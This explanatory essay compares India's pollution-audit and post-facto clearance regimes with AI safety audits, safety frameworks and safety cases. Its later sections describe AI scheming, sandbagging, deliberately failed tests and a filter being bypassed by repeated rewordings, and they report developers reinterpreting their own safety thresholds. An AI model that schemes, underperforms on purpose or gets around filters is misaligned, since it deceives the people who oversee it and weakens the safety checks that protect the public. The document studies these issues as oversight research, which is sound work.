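The backchecks in Gujarat were part of a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator. It tested what would happen if factories could no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment dealt with yearly pollution audits of working factories, not EIAs. The evidence is unusually good because a second team could measure what was coming out of the same chimney or drainpipe, which is impossible for a mine that has not been built yet.

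### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment, traces the audit system to that case. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and wastewater, and sent their findings to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

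The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Each audit team needed four people with degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. If the Board found a report inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void the auditor's reports on other plants.

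The prices suggested that none of this was working. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the average price of an audit at about 24,000 rupees, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and filling in the numbers some other way. Auditors who did the work honestly could hardly compete. A 2012 draft with the same title reports that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses.

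The Board thought the audits were too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory look. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audit requirement because the Board was not following up on the reports, but the court refused.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

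Under the reformed scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. The fee was slightly more than the average cost of the work, and the plant could not negotiate it or withhold it after a bad report.

Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These backchecks were unannounced and usually took place at the same sampling points within a couple of weeks of the audit. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which visits would be repeated. If one visit in five is backchecked, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has about an 89% chance that at least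 one will be repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

where the standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. They averaged the results for each auditor, giving air and water equal weight. Chance differences between two visits tend to cancel out in such an average, but a habit of reporting low does not. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

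Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old scheme. The researchers did not pass these results to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at both groups of plants.

### What the auditors reported

The clearest example is particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. Auditors under the old scheme reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% were. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, when only 19% were.

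The backchecks did not show the same cluster just under the limit. They would have if plants had been aiming to comply by a small margin to save money on filters. The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have been writing down a safe number without measuring anything, even when the true figure would have made the client look better.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old scheme falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, so roughly one reading in twenty still falsely showed compliance. Auditors in the reformed scheme still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues also found in their 2012 draft that false reporting was most common for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, both before and under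 the reform.

Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was working under the reformed scheme. The reform may have attracted better auditors, since the pay was good and more firms applied than the researchers could use, but that cannot explain a difference within the same firm. Incompetence cannot explain it either, because the firm had the same certification and technical skill under both schemes. The extra income also cannot explain it, because the firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients.

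The comparison is less precise when it uses the gap between each auditor's readings and the backchecks, because far fewer readings had a matching backcheck. The same-firm difference was still in the same direction, but a difference at least that large would appear about 12% of the time even if the reform had no effect.

An auditor who writes down a pollution reading without taking a sample knows that it is invented, so these auditors were probably not deceiving themselves. The accountants in the 2010 experiment, by contrast, favoured an imaginary employer on questions with no clear answer, and many may not have noticed. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that a government can deter deliberate falsification, but much weaker evidence that the same reforms would correct an honest expert's biased judgment.

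### What the factories did

Plants under the reformed scheme polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise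 could have been due to chance.

The average also depends heavily on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because the plants they came from had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the estimate of how much pollution fell.

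*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the same team's report to its funder, describes a companion experiment. Recently retired Board staff inspected a random half of a larger group of plants more often, raising inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Citations more than doubled, but costly penalties such as disconnection hardly increased. Pollution did not fall significantly, though the best estimate was a small reduction. These preliminary results suggest that finding more violations does little if violators expect only a letter rather than a costly penalty.

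The economists estimated the audit reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300 per plant. They called the figures far from definitive. To value the damage from pollution, they had to use the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters, and their estimate of abatement costs was incomplete.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers introduced all the changes except accuracy pay together, so nobody can say how much each of those contributed. Accuracy pay began a year later, and reported pollution in the reformed group then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the reformed scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could be responsible.

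Each part probably depends on the others. In the earlier model of shading, random assignment removes (r_f − r_h)V, the future business that a favourable report earns, while backchecks raise q, the chance of detection. With random assignment alone, an auditor could still invent the numbers without visiting the plant, or take a bribe from it. Plants could go on hiring lenient firms if backchecks were the only change. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without auditing more carefully, or hand part of it back to the client.

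The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants in one state, most of them in textiles, and ran for two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the backcheckers. The experiment also did not address the roughly 30% of plants in each group that filed no audit in a typical year, despite the threat of closure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old scheme these included some of the dirtiest plants.

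The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more truthful. He or she considered the old scheme too weak a comparison, since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. Beating a system everyone considered broken does not show that the reform would beat a well-run one, but the old scheme is a fair comparison for Indian EIAs because the proponent still chooses and pays the author. Duflo and colleagues made the same comparison in their report to the funder and suggested that the environment ministry could assign EIA consultants much as the reform assigned auditors. Backcheckers could then repeat an EIA's baseline measurements, though not its forecasts.

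### What Gujarat and India did next

The Board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and the reforms took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. According to 3ie, as of 2019 officials did this by reading the reports, and nobody went back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said the Board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later.

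Gujarat therefore kept part of a package that the economists had tested only as a whole. By dropping the backchecks, it also lost the best way to find out whether the remaining parts were enough.

Other states did not adopt the scheme. The boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of it but changed nothing. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform, and in 2019 their plants were still certifying their own compliance. Gujarat has since relied more on monitors that transmit live readings of particulate emissions. Plants across the state have them, and in Surat the readings support a market in pollution permits. J-PAL reports that plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30%. Monitoring offers another way to avoid relying on an auditor's word, though the Surat result does not replicate the audit experiment.

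In August 2025 the central government issued national audit rules that borrow some of Gujarat's ideas. Auditors are to be matched with projects by "a random assignment method" (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), and they may not audit a project if they have a financial interest in it or prepared its EIA. But another clause allows proponents to assign audits themselves, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not deal with conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. A new agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but the clause that sets this duty does not require repeat measurements.

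It is too early to judge the scheme's results. The National Productivity Council was appointed to run it in March 2026, according to the Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, and in late May it was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon. Enforcement may be a bigger problem than auditing. Almost half of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, so there may be nobody to act on an honest report.

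### What an AI audit scheme would have to copy

Certified auditors and a limit on how long they can serve one client would not be enough for an AI audit scheme to claim support from this experiment. The plants under the old system had both. The scheme would need the four features that the economists tested together:

1. Someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, and the developer cannot refuse or dismiss them. A random draw is harder with only a handful of qualified firms, each of which needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know the client is expensive.
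2. The auditor's fee is fixed in advance, covers the full cost of the tests and comes from a pool that the developer does not control.
3. A separate team repeats a random sample of the auditor's tests without warning. The developer would have to preserve the exact model and settings that the auditor used, because a different result from an updated model would prove nothing about the auditor.
4. Auditors earn more when the repeat tests confirm their findings.

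The scheme would also need results that a second team can check. A second team can rerun a set of hacking exercises or confirm that a safety filter was switched on, but it cannot remeasure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The evidence from Gujarat therefore applies much more to the test results in a risk report than to its conclusion about the overall risk. Even test results are harder to interpret than a chimney reading. If the second team gets a higher score from the model, the auditor may have been dishonest, or may just have been worse at drawing out what the model can do.

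Auditors would be easier to test on AI models than on factories. In their report to the funder, Duflo and colleagues discuss the economist Rahman's idea of slipping an extra $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. In Gujarat this would have meant asking factories to pollute more, so they ruled it out as impractical. A regulator could more easily have a harmless flaw planted in a test copy of a model, then see whether the auditor finds and reports it. This would test both skill and honesty, and the regulator would know the right answer in advance.

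Finally, a bad audit has to have consequences for the developer. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's Board had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants, and the plants that cleaned up were those that had the most to fear from the Board. If a developer can release its model whatever the auditor finds, better audits may still inform the public, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a safer model.

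## Approval after the project has begun

In 2016 Golden Realty began building a three-wing housing complex in Kamathipura, a former red-light district of Mumbai. A building project of more than 20,000 square metres needs environmental clearance before work starts. By the time the company approached the regulators, it had put up two wings of more than 30 storeys each. *Real Estate Projects Worth Thousands Of Crores Faced Demolitions* (Deshmane, 2026) reports that the company still had no clearance in February 2025, when it told the Supreme Court it had spent 1.17 billion rupees.

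Even an honest assessment of those towers would come too late to change much. But India's environment ministry has repeatedly offered post-facto clearance, which is approval after construction or operation has begun. The Supreme Court ruled on the practice three times between May 2025 and July 2026.

### How building first changes the answer

Suppose a project will cost 100 to build, be worth 130 to its owner and users, and do 50 of environmental harm. An impartial official deciding before construction should refuse it, because its net value would be 130 − 100 − 50 = −20.

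Suppose the developer builds without asking. The 100 can't be recovered, whatever the official decides. If construction has already done 20 of the harm, leaving 30, keeping the project is worth 130 − 30, or 100. Demolishing it costs another 10 and recovers nothing. So the same official, with the same values, should now approve the project.

The developer in this example got a different answer by spending the money first, even though nobody was biased. A conflict of interest adds to the problem. Once the money is spent, an adverse report may mean losing a building rather than just a plan, so the client has more reason to pressure whoever writes the report.

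The evidence is also worse once a project has begun. The consultants at Kuraloi could at least measure the air and water before anyone dug a pit. In *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2026), which settled the Indian dispute, the Supreme Court of India compared assessment before and after construction stage by stage. An assessor who arrives afterwards has no alternative site to consider and no undisturbed baseline. Local people may get a hearing, but the court thought this was usually a formality once a project was running, since they could not reverse what had already happened to their surroundings.

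### India's repeated amnesties

The ministry's 2006 rules forbid any construction or land preparation before clearance, except to secure the site. Until April 2024, breaking them could bring up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. But neither the rules nor the Environment (Protection) Act, the 1986 law behind them, covered what should happen to a building put up without clearance.

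The ministry filled this gap with repeated amnesties. The first came in 1998, under an earlier version of the rules, according to The Federal, an Indian news site. A circular of May 2002 let factories already in production apply late. The ministry issued more amnesties by memorandum in 2010, 2012 and 2013. The National Green Tribunal struck down the last two in 2015 and warned that "repetitive condonation" would encourage people to break the law again.

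On 14 March 2017 the ministry tried a different legal form, amending the 2006 rules themselves after publishing a draft and considering objections. The amnesty covered only projects already in violation on that date, and they had six months to apply. Even small projects had to go to the central government's experts instead of a state committee. An approved laboratory had to assess the damage, and there was no upper limit on what a company might have to pay for it. When opponents sued, a government lawyer promised the Madras High Court that this would "clearly and certainly be only a one-time measure". A court ordered an extension, and the application period ended on 13 April 2018.

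Three years later the tribunal told the ministry to write a proper procedure for handling violations. The ministry responded on 7 July 2021 with an office memorandum, an internal instruction that needs no public draft and does not go before Parliament. The memorandum had no closing date and covered any project that could have received clearance if the company had applied in time. The project had to stay shut until it received clearance. The company had to assess and repair the damage and pay 1% of the project's cost plus 0.25% of its turnover during the violation, or half that amount if the company reported itself.

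### The three Vanashakti rulings

The environmental group Vanashakti challenged the memorandum, and in January 2024 the Supreme Court suspended it. The court then heard that case together with challenges to the 2017 notification.

| Ruling | 2017 notification | 2021 memorandum | Clearances already granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025, two judges | Struck down | Struck down | Left standing |
| 18 November 2025, three judges, 2 to 1 | Question reopened | Question reopened | Left standing |
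| 29 July 2026, three judges | Upheld, but closed to new applicants | Quashed for the future | Left standing, unless someone challenges one on its merits |

In the first ruling, Justice Oka wrote that the violators were companies, property developers and public bodies that had "knowingly committed illegality", so they deserved no sympathy. Paying a penalty would not make a project lawful, and the project would have to be demolished. The ruling also barred the government from issuing similar amnesties. It was harsher on slow applicants than on quick ones, because companies that already had late clearance kept it, while those still waiting faced demolition.

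The court withdrew the ruling by 2 to 1 after a property developers' association asked it to reconsider, as Bawa (2025) reported in *Supreme Court Recalls 'Vanashakti' Judgment Which Barred Grant Of Post-Facto Environmental Clearances*. Chief Justice Gavai found that Oka's bench had overlooked two earlier decisions in which other two-judge benches had accepted both instruments. A two-judge bench cannot overrule another and has to refer the disagreement to a larger bench. Gavai also cited what demolition would destroy. Justice Chandran agreed only that the case needed another hearing, and left open whether the amnesties were lawful.

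Justice Bhuyan, who had sat on the original bench, dissented. He argued that in the earlier cases the court had spared particular projects under its special power to do "complete justice" between the parties, and that this did not make late clearance lawful in general. He thought the court could have helped the waiting applicants by amending one paragraph.

The third bench considered the question afresh. It held that clearance before construction is mandatory, and that breaking the rule ordinarily leads to closure, demolition and repair of the damage as well as a penalty. However, the government may create an exception through the same formal procedure it used to make the rule. The 2017 notification met that test, and the judges also approved of its fixed list of eligible projects and its deadline. They rejected the memorandum because officials had used an internal instruction to override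 a law, and because it would have allowed violations to be forgiven indefinitely.

The 2017 notification is therefore valid, but it now matters mainly as a model for future amnesties. Any new amnesty must be a formal notification under the 1986 Act, cover a limited class of projects for a limited time, and serve a public interest beyond the developer's own. A permissible type of project and a developer willing to pay are not enough. The court also kept its power to approve individual projects late in exceptional cases, as SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance* (2026) notes.

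The judges were more lenient toward projects that had already applied. Officials must finish processing every pending application, and may reopen those they had turned away only because of the earlier court orders. The Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* objects that the court criticised the memorandum for treating violators much like law-abiding companies, then did something similar for everyone who had already applied. The Leaflet's *Vanashakti III Doesn't Close the Door on Ex-Post Facto Environmental Clearance* goes further and calls the judgment a blueprint for the next round. Dutta, in *A weak legal foundation*, also doubts that the judgment will deter anyone. He is the lawyer who helped expose the copied assessment at Ratnagiri, and he has lost many disputes over clearances, but the history since 1998 supports his doubt.

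### How many projects used the route

The available counts are incomplete. Vision IAS's *Before doors closed, 55 projects benefited from 2017-2021 environmental amnesty* (2025) summarises an investigation by the journalist Jay Mazoomdaar. Between June 2017 and June 2021, the ministry's committee for violations met 46 times and recommended 112 projects, of which 55 received clearance. These included coal mines, cement plants, distilleries and an airport. According to Vision IAS, the other 57 received only terms of reference. The Federal, apparently drawing on the same investigation, reports at least 150 further projects at that stage.

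Thakur, writing in The Tribune, reports more than 100 clearances from March 2017 to January 2024. This is consistent with the figure of 55 by mid-2021, since it covers a much longer period. An iron and steel project in Maharashtra had operated for 12 years before it got clearance, and a mining operation in Telangana had operated for seven.

None of these figures shows how many violators the committee turned away or how many never applied. The property figures are especially uncertain, with industry estimates of the projects exposed to demolition in 2025 ranging from 60 to 300. A lawyer who assisted the developers' association estimated that 10 billion rupees or more of investment was at risk in about 300 projects, but told Deshmane that the true figure was "almost certainly higher". His minimum averages only 33 million rupees per project, whereas an industry official assumed an average of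 2 billion. Golden Realty's spending alone suggests that the lawyer's minimum is far too low.

### Demolish or forgive?

Gavai based his argument against demolition on 53 public projects worth nearly 200 billion rupees, including a 962-bed hospital in Odisha and plants for treating industrial waste water. The law permits projects of this kind. Knocking them down and then rebuilding them with the right paperwork would cause more pollution than leaving them alone.

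Restoration can do harm even when nobody intends to rebuild. In Mumbai, someone had filled in a century-old lake, and the city had turned the land into a public park. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, restoring the lake would have required cutting down mature trees, so the court refused to order it.

Demolishing or closing a project can also hurt people who were not at fault. In one case, the state pollution board itself had wrongly believed that a group of formaldehyde factories needed no clearance, and closing them would have put about 8,000 people out of work. Demolishing an unlawful tower can similarly harm the families who bought flats in it. Even some developers have a reasonable complaint. Serene Developers told the court that it applied in 2010 for approval of a housing project in Pune district and started building only after officials had left the application pending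 for more than 17 months.

These are good reasons to spare many of the buildings. The trouble is what other developers learn from it. Let G be what a developer saves by not waiting for clearance, F the penalty and repair costs it expects to pay, p the chance that officials order demolition and L what it would then lose. Building first pays when

G > F + pL

Suppose a project costs 2 billion rupees, clearance takes a year, and each month of delay costs the developer 5 million. G is then 60 million. Under the 2021 memorandum the basic penalty would be 1% of the project cost, or 20 million, and repairing the damage might cost another 10 million. If demolition would cost the developer the full 2 billion, building first pays as long as the chance of demolition is below 1.5%. After two decades of amnesties, a developer could easily believe the chance is that low.

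This leaves out prosecution, which was possible throughout the time the memorandum was in effect. But when the Maharashtra Pollution Control Board acted against Serene Developers, whose project cost more than 990 million rupees, the fine was 90,000 rupees. Since April 2024, civil penalties have replaced prosecution for the original breach, and a company can owe 100,000 rupees for every day the breach continues. Over a year that comes to 36.5 million rupees, which, if officials collect it, is enough to make waiting for approval cheaper in this example.

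Repeated amnesty is also unfair to companies that wait for clearance, because they pay interest in the meantime and lose customers to competitors that don't wait. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a research group, asked Deshmane why anyone would bother with an assessment and a public hearing when they could pay a small penalty later.

A court can sometimes leave a building standing and take away the developer's profit. When one developer had built more than its clearance allowed and many buyers had already moved in, the Supreme Court left the flats standing but charged the developer 1 billion rupees or 10% of the project's cost, whichever was higher. In a case about illegal mining, it demanded the full value of the minerals. Penalties of that size would remove the incentive to build first, even with no chance of demolition. But they deter developers only if developers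 expect them, and a developer reading the 2021 memorandum would have expected 1%. Money also cannot undo every harm. The 2026 judgment mentions the loss of rare species and the displacement of indigenous people as injuries that may be beyond repair.

### Late assessments of AI models

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is based on plans, but testers can't assess an AI model until it has been trained, so the developer has always spent a great deal of money by the time the results come in. The nearest equivalent to prior clearance is to assess the model before anyone uses it and judge the results against thresholds that the developer set before it knew how the model would perform.

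Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases in which one or the other of these seems to have slipped. It draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the subject, so it presents the cases as failures, but it also gives the companies' explanations.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published one, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card (Google's name for a system card). Gallagher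 infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. If so, the public had been using a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its model card.

Google also told the Midas Project that it had run additional safety tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If so, the assessment may have been done on time and only published late. This would be much less serious than testing after release, but outsiders would still have had no chance to object before the launch.

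Outsiders have a harder time noticing when a model is used inside a company or by people working for it. Anthropic's contractors had been using its models without the biological-weapons filters for months before the February 2026 risk report. The report omitted the contractors' platforms because the company had not thought of them as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the transcripts for harm, but by then it could no longer prevent any that it found.

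Periodic reports and yearly audits have the same limitation. A report with a cut-off date only a month before publication, like Anthropic's in August 2026, still misses any model released or changed in that month. An auditor who visits once a year may find that a company broke its own rules in the spring and that customers have been using the model involved ever since. That finding comes too late to serve as permission for what the company did, but it can still improve the company's behaviour next time, as the yearly audits in Gujarat did once they became honest.

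### Changing the rules as a threshold comes near

A threshold can't protect the decision from the money already spent if the developer changes or reinterprets it once a model is ready.

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Lying may well matter less in a tool that completes lines of code, but Gallagher replies that it could matter more in one that acts on its own. The exception for coding models would have been far more convincing if xAI had included it in the framework it published a week earlier.

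In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but argued that the text was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Neither thezvi nor another commentator, Steven Adler, found the text ambiguous. Nobody had the job of settling the dispute before the model went on sale, whereas in India a court could decide whether the ministry had stretched its own rules.

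Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. The company openly dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". An Indian company that waits for clearance while its rival builds has the same complaint. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weaker one for having no such rule, since a model is no less dangerous because a competitor has one too.

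Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original framework, gave a more interesting reason. He said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting otherwise could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a severe penalty for reporting a danger honestly can bias the assessment, much as an official who must either approve a hospital or have it demolished will look for reasons to approve it.

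Removing the penalty makes it easier to answer honestly, but the answer then matters less. When extra inspectors in Gujarat cited more factories but did not impose more costly penalties, pollution did not fall significantly. A developer could instead commit to a step short of a full pause, such as limiting who may use the model until the safeguards are ready. That would put less pressure on the people running the tests.

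The Indian judgment provides a useful test for such changes, although it has no legal force here. The judges accepted an exception that the government had made through the same public procedure as the rule. It covered a fixed group of projects, had an end date, and was made for a reason other than the developer's own losses. Anthropic's change was public, but it was permanent and applied to all its future models. xAI and OpenAI each interpreted an existing rule in a way that allowed a model they wanted to release. At least in Gallagher's account, neither named a public interest that a delay would have harmed. However, Anthropic was changing a voluntary promise for the future, whereas the Indian companies had already broken the law and wanted forgiveness.

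### Taking a model back

The best argument for post-facto clearance is that demolition wastes something useful. This argument has little force for a model that runs only on its developer's own servers. Unlike demolishing Golden Realty's towers, switching off access to the model is reversible. The developer can keep the weights and restore access if later tests go well, though it will have lost some revenue and perhaps some customers.

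Withdrawing a model can harm businesses that have built products around it, and they resemble the families who bought flats in good faith. Often the developer can move them back to an earlier version while it investigates. A regulator should therefore be much more willing to suspend a hosted model than to demolish a hospital. A developer that objects because of its sunk costs has a weak case, because suspension destroys nothing it has paid for. The regulator would still have to act quickly, since switching off a model does not undo a cyberattack already carried out with its help.

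Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, deleting its own copy does not take the model out of use. The developer also cannot restore a safeguard that someone has removed, and it usually cannot find out who is running the model. Theft of the weights would have the same result. A review after release could help people prepare for the model's risks, but refusing approval would no longer prevent the release. The assessment therefore has to be finished, and outsiders need to have read it, before the developer publishes the weights.

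## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases and risk reports

Some AI developers have let outsiders examine a model's safety case in detail. The reviewers judged these safety cases partly by the standards of older industries, where such documents have been routine for decades. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform writes the safety case, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. It makes sense for the operator to write it, since the operator knows the equipment best and has to run it safely. AI developers have copied the practice of writing their own safety cases, but they generally don't need a regulator to accept them.

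Even an official safety case can be badly wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case that missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

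### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "this model cannot break into a protected network". Evidence might be a test result or a record of past use, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Reviewers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt any part of the case.

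Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes software. A much simplified safety case might run like this:

1. Releasing the model to the public will not lead to a serious cyberattack, because 2 and 3 are both true.
2. The model cannot carry out an attack by itself. It solved 15% of a set of hacking exercises, and the developer's limit is 20%.
3. People cannot use it to help with an attack. In a test, its filter stopped 97% of harmful requests.

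The developer could have reported all these numbers honestly and still had plenty of room to favour the release. The top claim covers only the public, so it leaves out staff and contractors, who may use the model without the filter. The developer may have set the 20% threshold after seeing the score. It also chose a test that gave the model one attempt at each exercise. If the model has a 15% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 80% chance of solving it within ten attempts (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

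The safety case also depends on the unstated assumption that an attacker gives up after one refusal. If each new wording has an independent 3% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 50 wordings has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once.

A careful reader could spot the narrow scope and the missing assumption from the text, but would need records or access to the model to find out when the developer set the threshold or how the model performs with ten attempts.

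### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm this way only if it was as good as the best humans at avoiding detection and also had situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind tested Gemini and concluded that it did not have both abilities. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is much harder.

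*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public material.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing each other. They worked out for themselves how a model could cause harm inside a company, then compared their ideas with DeepMind's. Two of them checked the argument step by step for defeaters, which are reasons it might fail. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model.

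Many of the gaps the reviewers found concerned scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it. DeepMind had not explained what would make the case expire, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks.

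The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to argue that a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about sabotage. Even so, the CrowdStrike failure shows that DeepMind's premise was too strong.

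To weigh DeepMind's tests, two reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E,

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where P(E | C) is the chance of seeing E if C is true. Suppose that the claim is "this model lacks a dangerous ability", that it starts at 50%, and that a model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 30% of the time, a failure raises the probability of the claim to 76%. But the test may be a poor match for the real danger, or a capable model may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a capable model would fail 80% of the time, the same result raises the probability only to 54%.

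These numbers are invented. The reviewers reported their judgments in words because they thought any figures for Gemini would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the kind of tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use, which is the claim the safety decision depends on.

Readers have some reason to discount the criticism a little. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. Bloomfield helped create their review method, Assurance 2.0, so he had an interest in showing that it worked. The reviewers also held the document to the standard for a real deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one or written it as research. They praised it as unusually explicit, and DeepMind had itself published several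 possible defeaters, or reasons its argument might fail. Still, anyone can check the most important gaps, such as the missing definition, against the published text.

In a review like this, the reviewers cannot distinguish work that DeepMind never did from work it kept private. They found no full hazard analysis, for example, but acknowledged that one might exist.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

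The research organisation METR had much better access when it reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments. Two covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third covered the risk that AI would automate scientific research, including AI research.

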